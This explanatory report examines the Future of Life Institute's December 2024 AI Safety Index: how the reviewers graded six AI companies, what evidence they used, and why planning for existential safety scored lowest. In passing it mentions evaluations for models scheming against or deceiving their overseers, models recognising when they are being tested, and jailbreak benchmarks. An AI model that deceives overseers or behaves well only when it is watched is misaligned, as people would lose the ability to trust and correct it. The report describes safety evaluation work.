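# The Future of Life Institute's 2024 AI Safety Index

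## What was the 2024 index, and how were its grades produced?

The FLI AI Safety Index is a series of report cards on companies that develop general-purpose AI, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the first edition on 11 December 2024. Seven outside reviewers gave letter grades to the safety practices of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Zhipu AI, xAI and Meta in six domains. FLI then converted the letters into numbers and averaged them to produce an overall grade for each company. Anthropic came first with a C, and Meta came last with an F.

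FLI documented most of this procedure. It left a few steps unexplained, and some of those affect the grades.

### FLI and its reasons for grading companies

Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded FLI in 2014, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Volunteers ran the organisation at first, but it now has a full-time staff who work mostly on policy, public outreach and grants. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* page states that its mission is to steer transformative technologies, chiefly AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology, away from extreme, large-scale risks.

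FLI is an advocate as well as an assessor. In March 2023 it published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading laboratory announced such a pause.

FLI's stated aim, in Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the full report with its appendices, was to give companies an incentive to develop AI responsibly by promoting transparency, praising good practice and pointing out areas of concern. The incentive is reputational. In the launch press release, *AI Safety Index Released*, Hardin (2024) quoted Yoshua Bengio, one of the reviewers, as hoping that such comparisons would encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches. Companies need some idea of what would raise their grades for this to work, which is one reason to look closely at how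 the reviewers and FLI decided them.

Others had graded AI companies before the index. In October 2023 the UK government published 42 best-practice policies for AI safety, and six companies released their own safety policies at its request. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave each company 0, 1 or 2 points per policy. Anthropic scored highest, with 82% of the maximum, and Meta lowest, with 48%. FLI also credited two ongoing projects: AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what companies do about extreme risks, and the ratings of companies' risk management by SaferAI, a nonprofit.

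### The companies and the panel

FLI selected companies that it expected to be able to build the most powerful models by 2025. It included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, so that the index would represent leading companies worldwide. The six companies were not equally advanced. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 1300 on 1 November 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 1252, xAI's Grok-2 scored 1248 and Zhipu's GLM-4 scored 1234. FLI did not include Amazon or Microsoft, both of which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had scored the year before.

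Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and then FLI's president, invited the seven reviewers. The two best known are Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. David Krueger, also at the Université de Montréal, works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. Tegan Maharaj leads a laboratory on ecological risk and responsible AI at HEC Montréal, a business school. Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who was previously a visiting researcher at Google and an intern at DeepMind. Jessica Newman directs the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley and studies governance and policy. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

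The reviewers were volunteers, according to the index's web page, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024). FLI preferred academics to people from industry to reduce conflicts of interest. This limits financial ties but doesn't address the opinions reviewers already had of the companies. The panel was also fairly close-knit. Bengio, Krueger and Maharaj all belong to Mila, the Montréal research institute that Bengio founded, and Russell and Newman both work at Berkeley.

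### From evidence to letters

FLI's staff researched the companies, and the panel graded them. The staff first chose 42 indicators, the items of evidence for comparing the companies, and sorted them into the six domains. One domain covers safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Another covers existential safety, which means keeping AI that rivals or exceeds human ability under control so that it does not cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

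| Domain | Indicators | Examples | What a C meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; rewards for reporting model flaws | A serious effort with notable limitations |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks; watermarks; carbon offsets | Considerable effort and moderate protection |
| Safety frameworks | 8 | Risk thresholds; conditions for pausing | The framework will probably keep risk acceptable, and outside oversight encourages compliance |
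| Existential safety strategy | 4 | Plans for controlling advanced AI; safety research | The strategy will probably prevent catastrophe from superintelligent AI |
| Governance and accountability | 10 | Powers of the board; whistleblower protection; military work | Considerable effort that guides the company to put public safety first |
| Transparency and communication | 5 | Lobbying; leaders' statements on catastrophic risk | Lobbyists typically oppose safety regulation, transparency is moderate, and the company has acknowledged catastrophic risk |

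An indicator had to be relevant, meaning that academics and policymakers widely recognise its importance. It also had to allow comparison, so FLI left out precautions for which it could not find conclusive evidence of a difference between companies. This makes sense for a ranking, but less so for a grade that is supposed to reflect how safe a company's practices are in absolute terms, because the index can omit a precaution that every company neglects or keeps secret. Cybersecurity is probably an example. FLI asked companies about it at length but gave it no indicator of its own, and the index covers it mainly through what companies promise in their safety frameworks about protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work.

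FLI staff collected evidence from 14 May to 27 November 2024. Most of it was public: research papers, company policies, news reports, and the results of existing benchmarks and studies. For example, FLI used scores from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that checks what developers disclose about their models on 100 points. FLI recorded the date it took each benchmark result because companies update their models.

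The other source was a questionnaire with 78 questions and seven comment boxes. The questions ranged from how many cybersecurity staff a company had to the highest probability of a global catastrophe it would accept without pausing development. Companies could answer the open questions directly or send a link. Only xAI and Zhipu AI filled in the questionnaire. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent links to public documents, and OpenAI declined to take part.

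FLI compiled all this into a grading sheet for each domain, organized by company. It marked the facts that came from the questionnaire so reviewers could see where they were relying on a company's own word. The sheets run to 30 pages. Reviewers received them after 27 November and FLI published the results on 11 December, which left at most two weeks for grading, averaging and writing up.

Each reviewer gave a company one letter grade per domain, with a short justification and recommendations. They did not score the 42 indicators one by one. FLI told them to weigh the indicators as they judged best and to draw on anything else they knew. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had instead assigned a fixed number of points to each item and provided an open spreadsheet in which readers could change the scores and see the effect on the totals. One argument for FLI's approach is that a checklist would give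 a company's carbon offsets the same weight as its models' resistance to misuse, which few experts would accept. The drawback is that nobody outside the panel can reconstruct a grade from the evidence, and a company that wants a better one has to rely on the reviewers' comments to learn which shortcomings counted most.

FLI also told reviewers to use an absolute scale, so that each of the six companies' grades would depend on its own conduct and not on how it compared with the others. The grading sheets defined A, B, C, D and F for each domain and left the pluses and minuses to the reviewers. But FLI had also given reviewers some relative cues by colouring the cells for several indicators to mark better and worse performers. It is impossible to tell whether the colours swayed any of the reviewers.

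The grading standards were considerably stricter in some domains than in others, as the table's last column shows. To earn a C for existential safety, a company needed a strategy that would probably work against superintelligent AI, while a company whose lobbyists typically opposed safety regulation could still get a C for transparency and communication. The overall grade averages the domain grades despite these differences.

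FLI chose one group of reviewers to grade existential safety strategy and another to grade current harms, based on their expertise. It invited all seven reviewers to grade the other four domains, but some graded only those they knew best. Every domain had at least four graders. FLI published the domain averages but not the individual grades, so readers can't check how much the reviewers agreed. For example, an average near 1.0 could come from four reviewers who all gave a D or from a panel split between C and F.

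FLI told reviewers in the grading sheets that it would add a small bonus to the averages of xAI and Zhipu AI, because larger companies with stronger models pose more risk and should meet a higher standard. It later dropped the bonus for simplicity. Reviewers had therefore graded the two smaller companies believing that FLI would adjust for their size. Perhaps one or two would have been more lenient otherwise.

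### From letters to an overall grade

FLI converted letter grades to numbers on the scale that American universities use for grade averages. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 1.0 for a D, 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Neighbouring grades are mostly 0.3 apart, a distance this report calls a grade step. The exception that matters here is the 0.7 gap between a D- and an F.

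The Future of Life Institute report does not include a formula for the overall score, but the numbers point to one. Anthropic's six domain scores give

(2.67 + 2.83 + 1.67 + 1.57 + 2.42 + 1.63) / 6 = 12.79 / 6 = 2.13,

which is exactly its published overall score. The same sum works for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. So the overall score appears to be a plain average in which every domain counts for a sixth. One consequence is that the four indicators on existential safety carry as much weight together as the ten on governance.

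For the other two companies, the published overall score differs slightly from the average of the domain scores, though not by enough to change either letter grade. Meta's printed domain scores average 0.67, but FLI published 0.65. Zhipu AI's average 1.125, but FLI published 1.11. Both gaps are larger than the 0.01 that rounding to two decimals could explain at most. There may be a small error in the underlying figures, or a late correction may have been made to only one table.

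The conversion from numbers back to letters is also inferred, and it has a larger effect. All 36 domain grades and all six overall grades are consistent with giving each company the highest letter whose value its score fully reached. Anthropic, for example, scored 2.67 for risk assessment and received a C+ (2.3), although the nearest letter was a B- (2.7). FLI seems to have kept this rule, since on the scorecard of its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) a score of 2.67 is again a C+, and 0.98 is a D-.

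Rounding down is a defensible convention, but it made the published letters look harsher than the scores. With rounding to the nearest letter, 15 of the 36 domain grades would have been one letter higher. Google DeepMind, which scored 1.55 overall, would have received a C- instead of the D+ it shared with OpenAI, which scored 1.32. Meta, which scored 0.65, would have received a D- instead of an F. The scale has no letter between D- and F, so every score below 0.7 became an F. In a domain with four graders, one reviewer giving Meta a D+ instead of an F would have been enough to raise its overall grade to a D-. The numerical scores are a better guide than the letters when two companies are close.

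### The penalty for not answering the survey

FLI wanted companies to fill in its questionnaire, so it lowered the transparency and communication scores of those that did not. It told reviewers to leave participation out of their own grades for that domain, to avoid counting it twice. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta should all have received the deduction, since none of them returned the questionnaire.

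The size of the deduction is unclear. In the main text, FLI called it "one grade step", which would normally mean the distance between neighbouring grades such as C and C+, about 0.3. In the grading sheet, FLI told reviewers it would deduct "one grade point", which would normally mean 1.0, the distance from a C to a B. The table adds each amount back to the published scores. It omits Meta, for a reason explained below.

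| Company | Transparency score | With 0.3 restored | With 1.0 restored | Overall score | With 0.3 restored | With 1.0 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.63 | 1.93 | 2.63 | 2.13 | 2.18 | 2.30 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.13 | 1.43 | 2.13 | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| OpenAI | 0.88 | 1.18 | 1.88 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.49 |

The two companies that answered the survey, xAI and Zhipu AI, had the highest published transparency scores, 2.23 and 2.17. Whether the reviewers also rated them above Anthropic before the penalty depends on how one ambiguous word is read. If the penalty was 0.3, they did, because Anthropic's score before the deduction was 1.93. If it was a full point, the reviewers had rated Anthropic first, at 2.63, and the deduction alone moved it to third.

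The penalty affects the overall grades less because it applies to only one of the six domains. A full-point deduction would still have dropped Google DeepMind below a C- and moved Anthropic from the very edge of a C+ to a C.

FLI's descriptions of the abandoned bonus give conflicting evidence about what it meant by a "step". The grading sheet set the bonus at a third of a "grade step", while the main text set it at a third of a "point". If these were the same bonus, a step was a full point, and the survey penalty was probably a full point too. But FLI also wrote that dropping the bonus did not change the ranking, and a third of a point would have raised Zhipu AI from 1.11 to 1.44, past OpenAI's 1.32. The remark about the ranking holds only for a smaller bonus, such as a third of 0.3, which would have left Zhipu AI at 1.21. A full point still seems slightly more likely, because the grading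 sheet's instruction is the more specific evidence.

The deduction's effect on Meta can't be determined, because Meta's published transparency score is zero, the lowest the scale allows. Before the deduction, the score could have been anywhere from zero to 0.3 on one reading, or from zero to 1.0 on the other. A prior score of 0.3 would have been enough to raise Meta's overall result to 0.70, a D-, so the missing questionnaire may have given Meta the only overall F in the index. It may equally have made no difference, since FLI's instructions reserved an F in this domain for companies that try to block safety regulation and disparage concern about catastrophic risks, and the reviewers faulted Meta's leadership for disparaging such concern.

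## What did each company receive, and on what evidence?

Anthropic finished first in five of the six domains, and xAI finished first in the sixth, transparency and communication. The highest grade was Anthropic's B- for current harms. The table gives each letter grade and the average score it came from, which FLI apparently rounded down.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety strategy | Governance and accountability | Transparency and communication |
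|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.67) | B- (2.83) | D+ (1.67) | D+ (1.57) | C+ (2.42) | D+ (1.63) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.50) | D- (0.80) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.68) | D (1.13) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | D+ (1.68) | D- (0.90) | D- (0.93) | D+ (1.43) | D- (0.88) |
| Zhipu AI | D (1.11) | D+ (1.55) | D+ (1.50) | F (0.35) | F (0) | D (1.18) | C (2.17) |
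| xAI | D- (0.75) | F (0) | D (1.00) | F (0.35) | F (0.35) | F (0.57) | C (2.23) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D+ (1.50) | D (1.18) | F (0.35) | F (0.17) | D- (0.80) | F (0) |

The evidence behind these grades dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced the ones involved.

### Risk assessment

A C in this domain required a serious effort, while a D meant that the company's assessments were not enough to gauge its models' risk. The grades were based mainly on whether companies ran dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can cause severe harm or help someone cause it. The Future of Life Institute recorded the following for each company's flagship model.

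| Tested for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Zhipu AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Acting autonomously | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scheming against its overseers | No | Only by an outside group | Yes | No | No | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Partly, after release | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

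Google DeepMind had the broadest coverage, but Anthropic scored higher. Anthropic's work with government AI safety institutes impressed the panel most. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published detailed results. OpenAI gave two outside groups several weeks of access to o1-preview: Apollo Research, which looked for deception, and METR, a nonprofit that tested what the model could do autonomously. Google DeepMind also let outsiders test Gemini 1.5 Pro, and they could turn off its safety filters, but the company did not name the testers.

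Testers who leave a model's safeguards on may underestimate how dangerous it is. The model might refuse to answer questions about pathogens during the test but answer them for an attacker who gets past the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI tested versions without the usual safeguards. Meta reported doing so only for its cyberattack tests, although anyone could download its model and remove the safeguards.

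Some companies also ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. In Anthropic's trial, 30 participants spent ten hours answering harmful biological questions. One group used Claude, a second used a version of Claude without harmlessness training, and a third had only Google. If the groups were equal, each had ten people, so the trial could have missed a small or moderate effect. Meta's trials included a hacking challenge with 62 volunteers and an exercise in which pairs spent six hours planning a chemical or biological attack with or without AI.

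The reviewers singled out OpenAI's studies for praise. In its largest biology study, 44 experts with PhDs compared o1-preview's answers with answers from other experts who could use Google. This shows how good the model's answers are, but not how much they would help an attacker. One reviewer called for larger trials with a wider scope. But in the index's July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that none of the nine companies it then graded had run an uplift trial on the flagship model it assessed.

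xAI scored exactly 0, which means that every reviewer who graded it in this domain gave it an F. It had published no substantive safety tests of Grok-2. In the questionnaire, xAI named two firms, Surge and Scale, that had helped with testing before release, but it gave no results. It also answered that it did not assess risks before training and had not consulted experts on biological, chemical or cyber risks. As for checking models for dangerous capabilities during training, it considered the question inapplicable because its models were "not frontier". This is a weak excuse, since Grok-2 was only four points behind Meta's Llama 3.1 on Chatbot Arena. Tegan Maharaj, one of the reviewers, told TIME that some companies were "not even doing the basics" and that xAI, Zhipu AI and Meta could start by adopting existing guidelines.

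Zhipu AI's D+ relied heavily on the company's own account of its practices. It reported that it forecast dangerous capabilities before training and had an outside company test its model, but much of this was not public. Meta had published far more but scored slightly lower, and the panel's published comments don't explain why.

### Current harms

A company had to protect the public effectively to earn a B, but only moderately to earn a C. The panel had results from four benchmarks. AIR-Bench 2024 contains 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories and measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. SEAL, a leaderboard run by the company Scale, counts how often prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards succeed. In the Gray Swan Jailbreaking Arena, people compete to defeat models' safeguards. TrustLLM averages scores for qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy.

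| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024: refusal rate, higher is better | 0.927 | 0.822 | 0.630 | 0.587 |
| SEAL: violations, lower is better | 16 | 8 | 67 | 10 |
| Gray Swan: successful jailbreaks per 100 requests | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| TrustLLM: average, higher is better | 0.757 | 0.741 | 0.722 (o1-preview) | 0.731 |

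These results don't give a consistent ranking. Llama refused the fewest requests on AIR-Bench but had fewer SEAL violations than Claude, which had refused the most. One possible explanation is that a model can refuse a wide range of plainly worded requests and still comply when a prompt is cleverly written. The companies' average scores on TrustLLM were close, ranging from 0.696 for Zhipu AI's GLM-4 Plus to 0.757, with xAI's Grok-2 at 0.721.

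Gemini resisted best and GPT-4o worst on both jailbreaking benchmarks, so the panel described OpenAI's models as particularly vulnerable. But elsewhere in the index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) treated o1-preview as OpenAI's flagship, and neither benchmark had tested it. There were also no jailbreaking results for xAI or Zhipu AI. FLI announced in its two-page summary that all the flagship models were vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but the benchmarks in its grading sheets supported this for only three of the six.

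None of this shows how current models perform. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that in its tests it had broken the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Meta received a low grade largely because it publishes the weights of its best models. The reviewers objected that anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and then use it for harm. Llama's benchmark results would offer little reassurance about a retrained model, because Llama was tested with its safeguards intact. Google DeepMind, xAI and Zhipu AI had also released weights, but only for smaller models.

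Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that open models are safer because more people can scrutinise them. The policy has benefits recognised elsewhere in the index, since outside researchers can study the model freely and users can run it without sending Meta their data. But the panel's objection seems stronger where a model has dangerous capabilities, because a company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

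The rest of the evidence mostly favoured Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind added an imperceptible watermark, SynthID, to the text, images and video its models generated, which the reviewers considered a leading practice. OpenAI labelled generated images only in their metadata, which is trivial to remove. Anthropic and Zhipu AI were the only companies that did not train on users' conversations by default. The reviewers criticised xAI for reportedly powering a data centre with gas turbines.

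### Safety frameworks

All six companies had already promised to publish a safety framework. On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced that 16 companies, including these six, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They pledged to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, strengthen safeguards as risk rose, and say when they would pause development. According to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the frameworks were due by the next summit in France, which took place in February 2025.

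Only three of the six had published a framework by the time of the index.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Risks with set thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | The same weapons; cyberattacks; persuasion; autonomy | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; autonomy; automated AI research |
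| If safeguards aren't ready | Interim measures, then withdrawing the model or deleting its weights; limits on further training | No release above "medium" risk; no further development above "high" | A pause, or extra precautions such as more precise tests |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, whom the board can overrule | No one named in the grading sheet |
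| Outside checks | Review of compliance with procedures about once a year | Independent audits, at intervals OpenAI chooses | Under consideration |

None of the three frameworks reached a C, which required a framework that would probably keep risk acceptable. Reviewers found Anthropic's the most comprehensive because it explained how the company would carry out its policy, and they thought its plans for outside oversight were the best but still insufficient. The other two were too vague for outsiders to judge whether they would work. No framework was specific enough about what would trigger a pause.

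The scores for Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI are more puzzling. FLI's instructions allowed reviewers to give a D for a framework still in development, and the deadline was two months away, yet all three companies scored 0.35. With four to seven reviewers, that average is possible only if half gave a D- (0.7) and half gave an F (0), so none gave a D.

This was arguably harsh on xAI. It had told FLI that it was writing a framework and had chosen two thresholds for restricting access to its models: the skill of an expert virologist and the ability to attack critical infrastructure. Meta and Zhipu AI had offered less but received the same score. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which had published frameworks, scored only about half a grade point higher.

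Meta and xAI soon published safety frameworks, though xAI's was a draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed both among twelve examples in March 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's framework was no longer a draft by July 2026, while Zhipu AI, by then called Z.ai, still had none. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has revised its policy seven times since the October 2024 version that the panel graded, and not every change made it stricter.

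Later research supports the panel's low opinion of what companies had published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to check whether it had kept them. A company that matched its best peer on every point would score 54%, three times the median.

### Governance and accountability

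In this domain, the index graded companies on whether they could put safety ahead of profit when the two conflicted. A grade of C meant a company had made considerable efforts toward this, and a D meant it had made minimal efforts.

Anthropic's C+ was based largely on its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company. The trust can appoint and remove a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. In 2024 it did not yet have that majority, and only one of the four directors was independent, so the reviewers were partly rewarding a structure that had not yet been seriously tested.

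A nonprofit controlled OpenAI and capped investors' returns, and reviewers praised this original arrangement. But when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he returned within days and several directors left. By late 2024 the board was considering turning OpenAI into a for-profit public benefit corporation and giving Altman equity. OpenAI had also disbanded the team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems after the team's leaders resigned.

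Another problem was that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company. The agreements never expired, and signatories could not reveal that they existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing vested shares that could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it in May 2024, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, but had begun removing them and told former employees that they were free to raise safety concerns.

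Google DeepMind earned credit for its mission and safety commitments, but the panel doubted that it could put safety first inside a profit-driven parent company. DeepMind had tried to win more independence from Google in 2021 and failed. At Meta, Zuckerberg controlled 61% of the shareholder vote, and FLI found no internal body that reviewed the release of AI models.

xAI had registered as a benefit corporation, but Elon Musk was both its chief executive and its only director, so no one on the board could overrule him. Its questionnaire answers were unusually candid. When FLI asked about internal bodies that review releases, xAI replied that this was "Not E's style", presumably meaning Musk's. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, described his own auditing role as going to "various random meetings to see what's happening". xAI had no safety team yet, though it was starting interviews. These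 answers fit its F, and FLI would probably not have learned most of this without them.

Zhipu AI reported 50 people in its information security centre, but 48 of them worked on controlling the content its models produced. The company said it was "not convenient to disclose" its board's powers. Reviewers gave it some credit for following Chinese safety regulations and sharing risk data with the authorities.

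### Transparency and communication

The grades in this domain depended at least as much on companies' politics as on their openness. The grading scale combined a company's position on safety regulation, how much it disclosed, and whether its leaders acknowledged that AI could cause a catastrophe.

The main test of the companies' positions on regulation was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta lobbied against the bill, and all three had also tried to weaken the EU's AI Act. Anthropic lobbied for amendments that weakened the bill, then told the governor that the amended version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Musk publicly supported the bill.

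That support is a large part of why xAI earned a C without having published any safety evaluations. Musk had also been warning about extreme risks from AI since 2014, and two of xAI's co-founders had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. The reviewers criticised xAI for sharing nothing about its risk assessments, but disclosure was only one of the three elements. Zhipu AI scored almost as well. Its chief executive had signed a statement on catastrophic risk, and the company reported that it gave test results to its government before releasing a model. Neither company received the deduction for not answering the survey.

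Meta's score of 0 shows most clearly how little disclosure counted. The only numerical measure of openness in the evidence was Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covered four of the six companies. Meta's Llama 2 met 60 of its 100 criteria, against 51 for Anthropic's Claude 3, 49 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 47 for Google's Gemini. But Meta had opposed SB 1047, and its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, had called fears of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". FLI reserved an F on its grading scale for that combination. The Stanford figures are therefore a better guide to which companies disclosed the most about their models.

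## Why was planning for existential safety the weakest area?

None of the six companies had published an official plan for controlling AI more capable than people, and three had published almost no research on the problem. The demanding grading standard also lowered the scores.

The six existential safety scores average 0.69, the lowest of any domain. Safety frameworks average 0.74, and the other four domains average between 1.34 and 1.78. The gap between the bottom two is too small to mean much. Averaging the published letter grades instead of the scores reverses their order, with safety frameworks at 0.45 and existential safety at 0.50.

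Planning for existential safety was the lowest-scoring domain only for Anthropic (1.57) and Zhipu AI (0). Google DeepMind (1.10) did worst on safety frameworks, xAI (0.35) on risk assessment, and OpenAI (0.93) and Meta (0.17) on transparency and communication.

The averages show that every reviewer gave Zhipu AI an F and all but one gave Meta an F. Half gave xAI an F and the other half gave it a D-. At least one reviewer must have given Anthropic a C- or better, because its average was above a D+.

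### What the panel read

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet defined the grades by how well a company's strategy would work against superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. An A required strong quantitative guarantees against catastrophe. A B required a strategy that would very likely prevent catastrophe, and a C required one that probably would. A D meant the strategy might reduce some large risks, and an F meant the company had no strategy or a useless one.

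The panel had evidence on each company's strategy, goals for future AI, safety research and support for outside researchers. All six companies had said they intended to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, AI that rivals or exceeds human ability.

Anthropic's main document was *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), a post of about 6,200 words. Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would be, that is, making an AI system's goals match what people want. It therefore described three scenarios:

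- **Optimistic:** alignment is fairly easy. Anthropic would concentrate on beneficial uses of AI and on problems such as toxic output and shifts in power.
- **Intermediate:** catastrophe is plausible but avoidable. Anthropic would try to identify the dangers and develop safe ways to train AI.
- **Pessimistic:** alignment may be impossible. Anthropic would provide evidence that existing safety techniques are insufficient and push to halt AI progress.

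Anthropic planned research in six areas, partly to find out which scenario was real. One area was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a model performs internally. Anthropic hoped this might eventually allow something like a code review of a model.

The reviewers thought Anthropic understood the technical problems well, including the possibility of a model deceiving people or recognising when it was being tested. They still considered its approach unlikely to prevent the major risks of superintelligence. This seems fair, because Anthropic's plan for the intermediate scenario relied on techniques that did not yet exist, and its plan for the pessimistic one relied on others agreeing to stop.

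OpenAI set out general principles in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), such as releasing weaker systems first to learn from them. The reviewers found these reasonable but did not consider them a plan. OpenAI had been more specific when it announced its Superalignment team later that year. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast computing power to have it work on aligning superintelligence. This involved several steps:

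1. AI systems would help people judge work that was too difficult for them to check alone, an approach called scalable oversight.
2. Automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. The team would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them.

This was arguably the most concrete plan any of the six companies had published, but OpenAI had disbanded the team by the time the panel graded it. Fortune had also reported that 14 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety researchers left in 2024. The reviewers thought scalable oversight might work but was too underdeveloped to rely on.

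The panel assessed Google DeepMind mainly on a 2024 research summary by the company's AGI safety and alignment team. The team had focused on its own version of scalable oversight, on interpretability, and on testing whether models could cause a catastrophe. It acknowledged that these efforts "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk", and was working on a more systematic approach. It explained that even perfect oversight during training might not be enough, because a model could behave differently in situations unlike those it was trained on. The panel called the team's research useful but immature, and objected that blog posts by staff don't show what the whole organisation plans to do.

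xAI had no published strategy, only Elon Musk's view that an AI should be "maximally curious". Musk argued that such an AI would favour humanity because people make the universe more interesting, and that programming morality into it raises the question of whose morality to use. But curiosity about people doesn't imply concern for them. Scientists are curious about laboratory mice, and the mice often do badly out of it.

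Meta also lacked a strategy for advanced AI. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Zuckerberg argued that public scrutiny helps prevent unintentional catastrophes too. Scrutiny helps only if the people inspecting a model can recognise dangerous goals in it, and researchers at the other companies were still trying to work out how to do that.

The reviewers thought Meta's openness and xAI's ambition to give everyone access to truthful AI might keep power from becoming too concentrated. This may be why neither company scored zero. Zhipu AI had published no strategy, and FLI found only one relevant English-language paper by the company.

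Anthropic probably scored highest because it had explained how its research fitted into a strategy. The amount of research doesn't explain the order of the top three. In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind with 24 relevant safety publications in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic with 18 and OpenAI with 14.

### Was the standard too high?

Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, doubts that any company using current methods could meet the standard for an A. In a statement on the index's Future of Life Institute page, he said that nothing the companies were doing provided a quantitative guarantee of safety. He doubted that such guarantees were possible for "giant black boxes" trained on vast quantities of data, and expected the problem to get harder as systems grew. He said the current approach to AI might be "a dead end" if it cannot provide these guarantees.

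Developers build a large neural network through training, which adjusts billions of numbers, rather than by writing the rules it follows. They then learn what the network does mostly by testing it. Tests cover only a sample of situations, and a capable model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested.

In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute quoted Russell as wanting proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. Testing alone could not establish this, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 300 million years of operation without a failure. Running many copies at once would not solve the problem, because they would share the same flaws. A company would need to understand the system well enough to calculate the risk.

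Russell contrasted this target with the risks that AI executives concede, which range from one in ten to one in three. Even spread over a century, a risk of one in ten is about one in a thousand per year, or 100,000 times Russell's target.

Russell's statement that companies have no such guarantee is well supported. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute looked for a public plan with quantitative limits on the risk of losing control and found none at the nine companies it graded. Russell also raised the possibility that black boxes can never support such a guarantee, which is a conjecture.

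An A was out of reach for every company on the list because all of them build large neural networks, but this did not affect the results, since none came close to an A. The requirement for a C matters more. Nobody knows how to control superintelligent AI, so a company could do the best research in the world and still get a D.

FLI answers that it meant the scale to be absolute. If no available strategy is likely to work, every company should get a low grade. The companies' announced plans to build artificial general intelligence also justify this standard. This is a good defence of the grades, but a weaker defence of calling existential safety the worst area, because that compares it with domains such as governance, where FLI rewarded effort.

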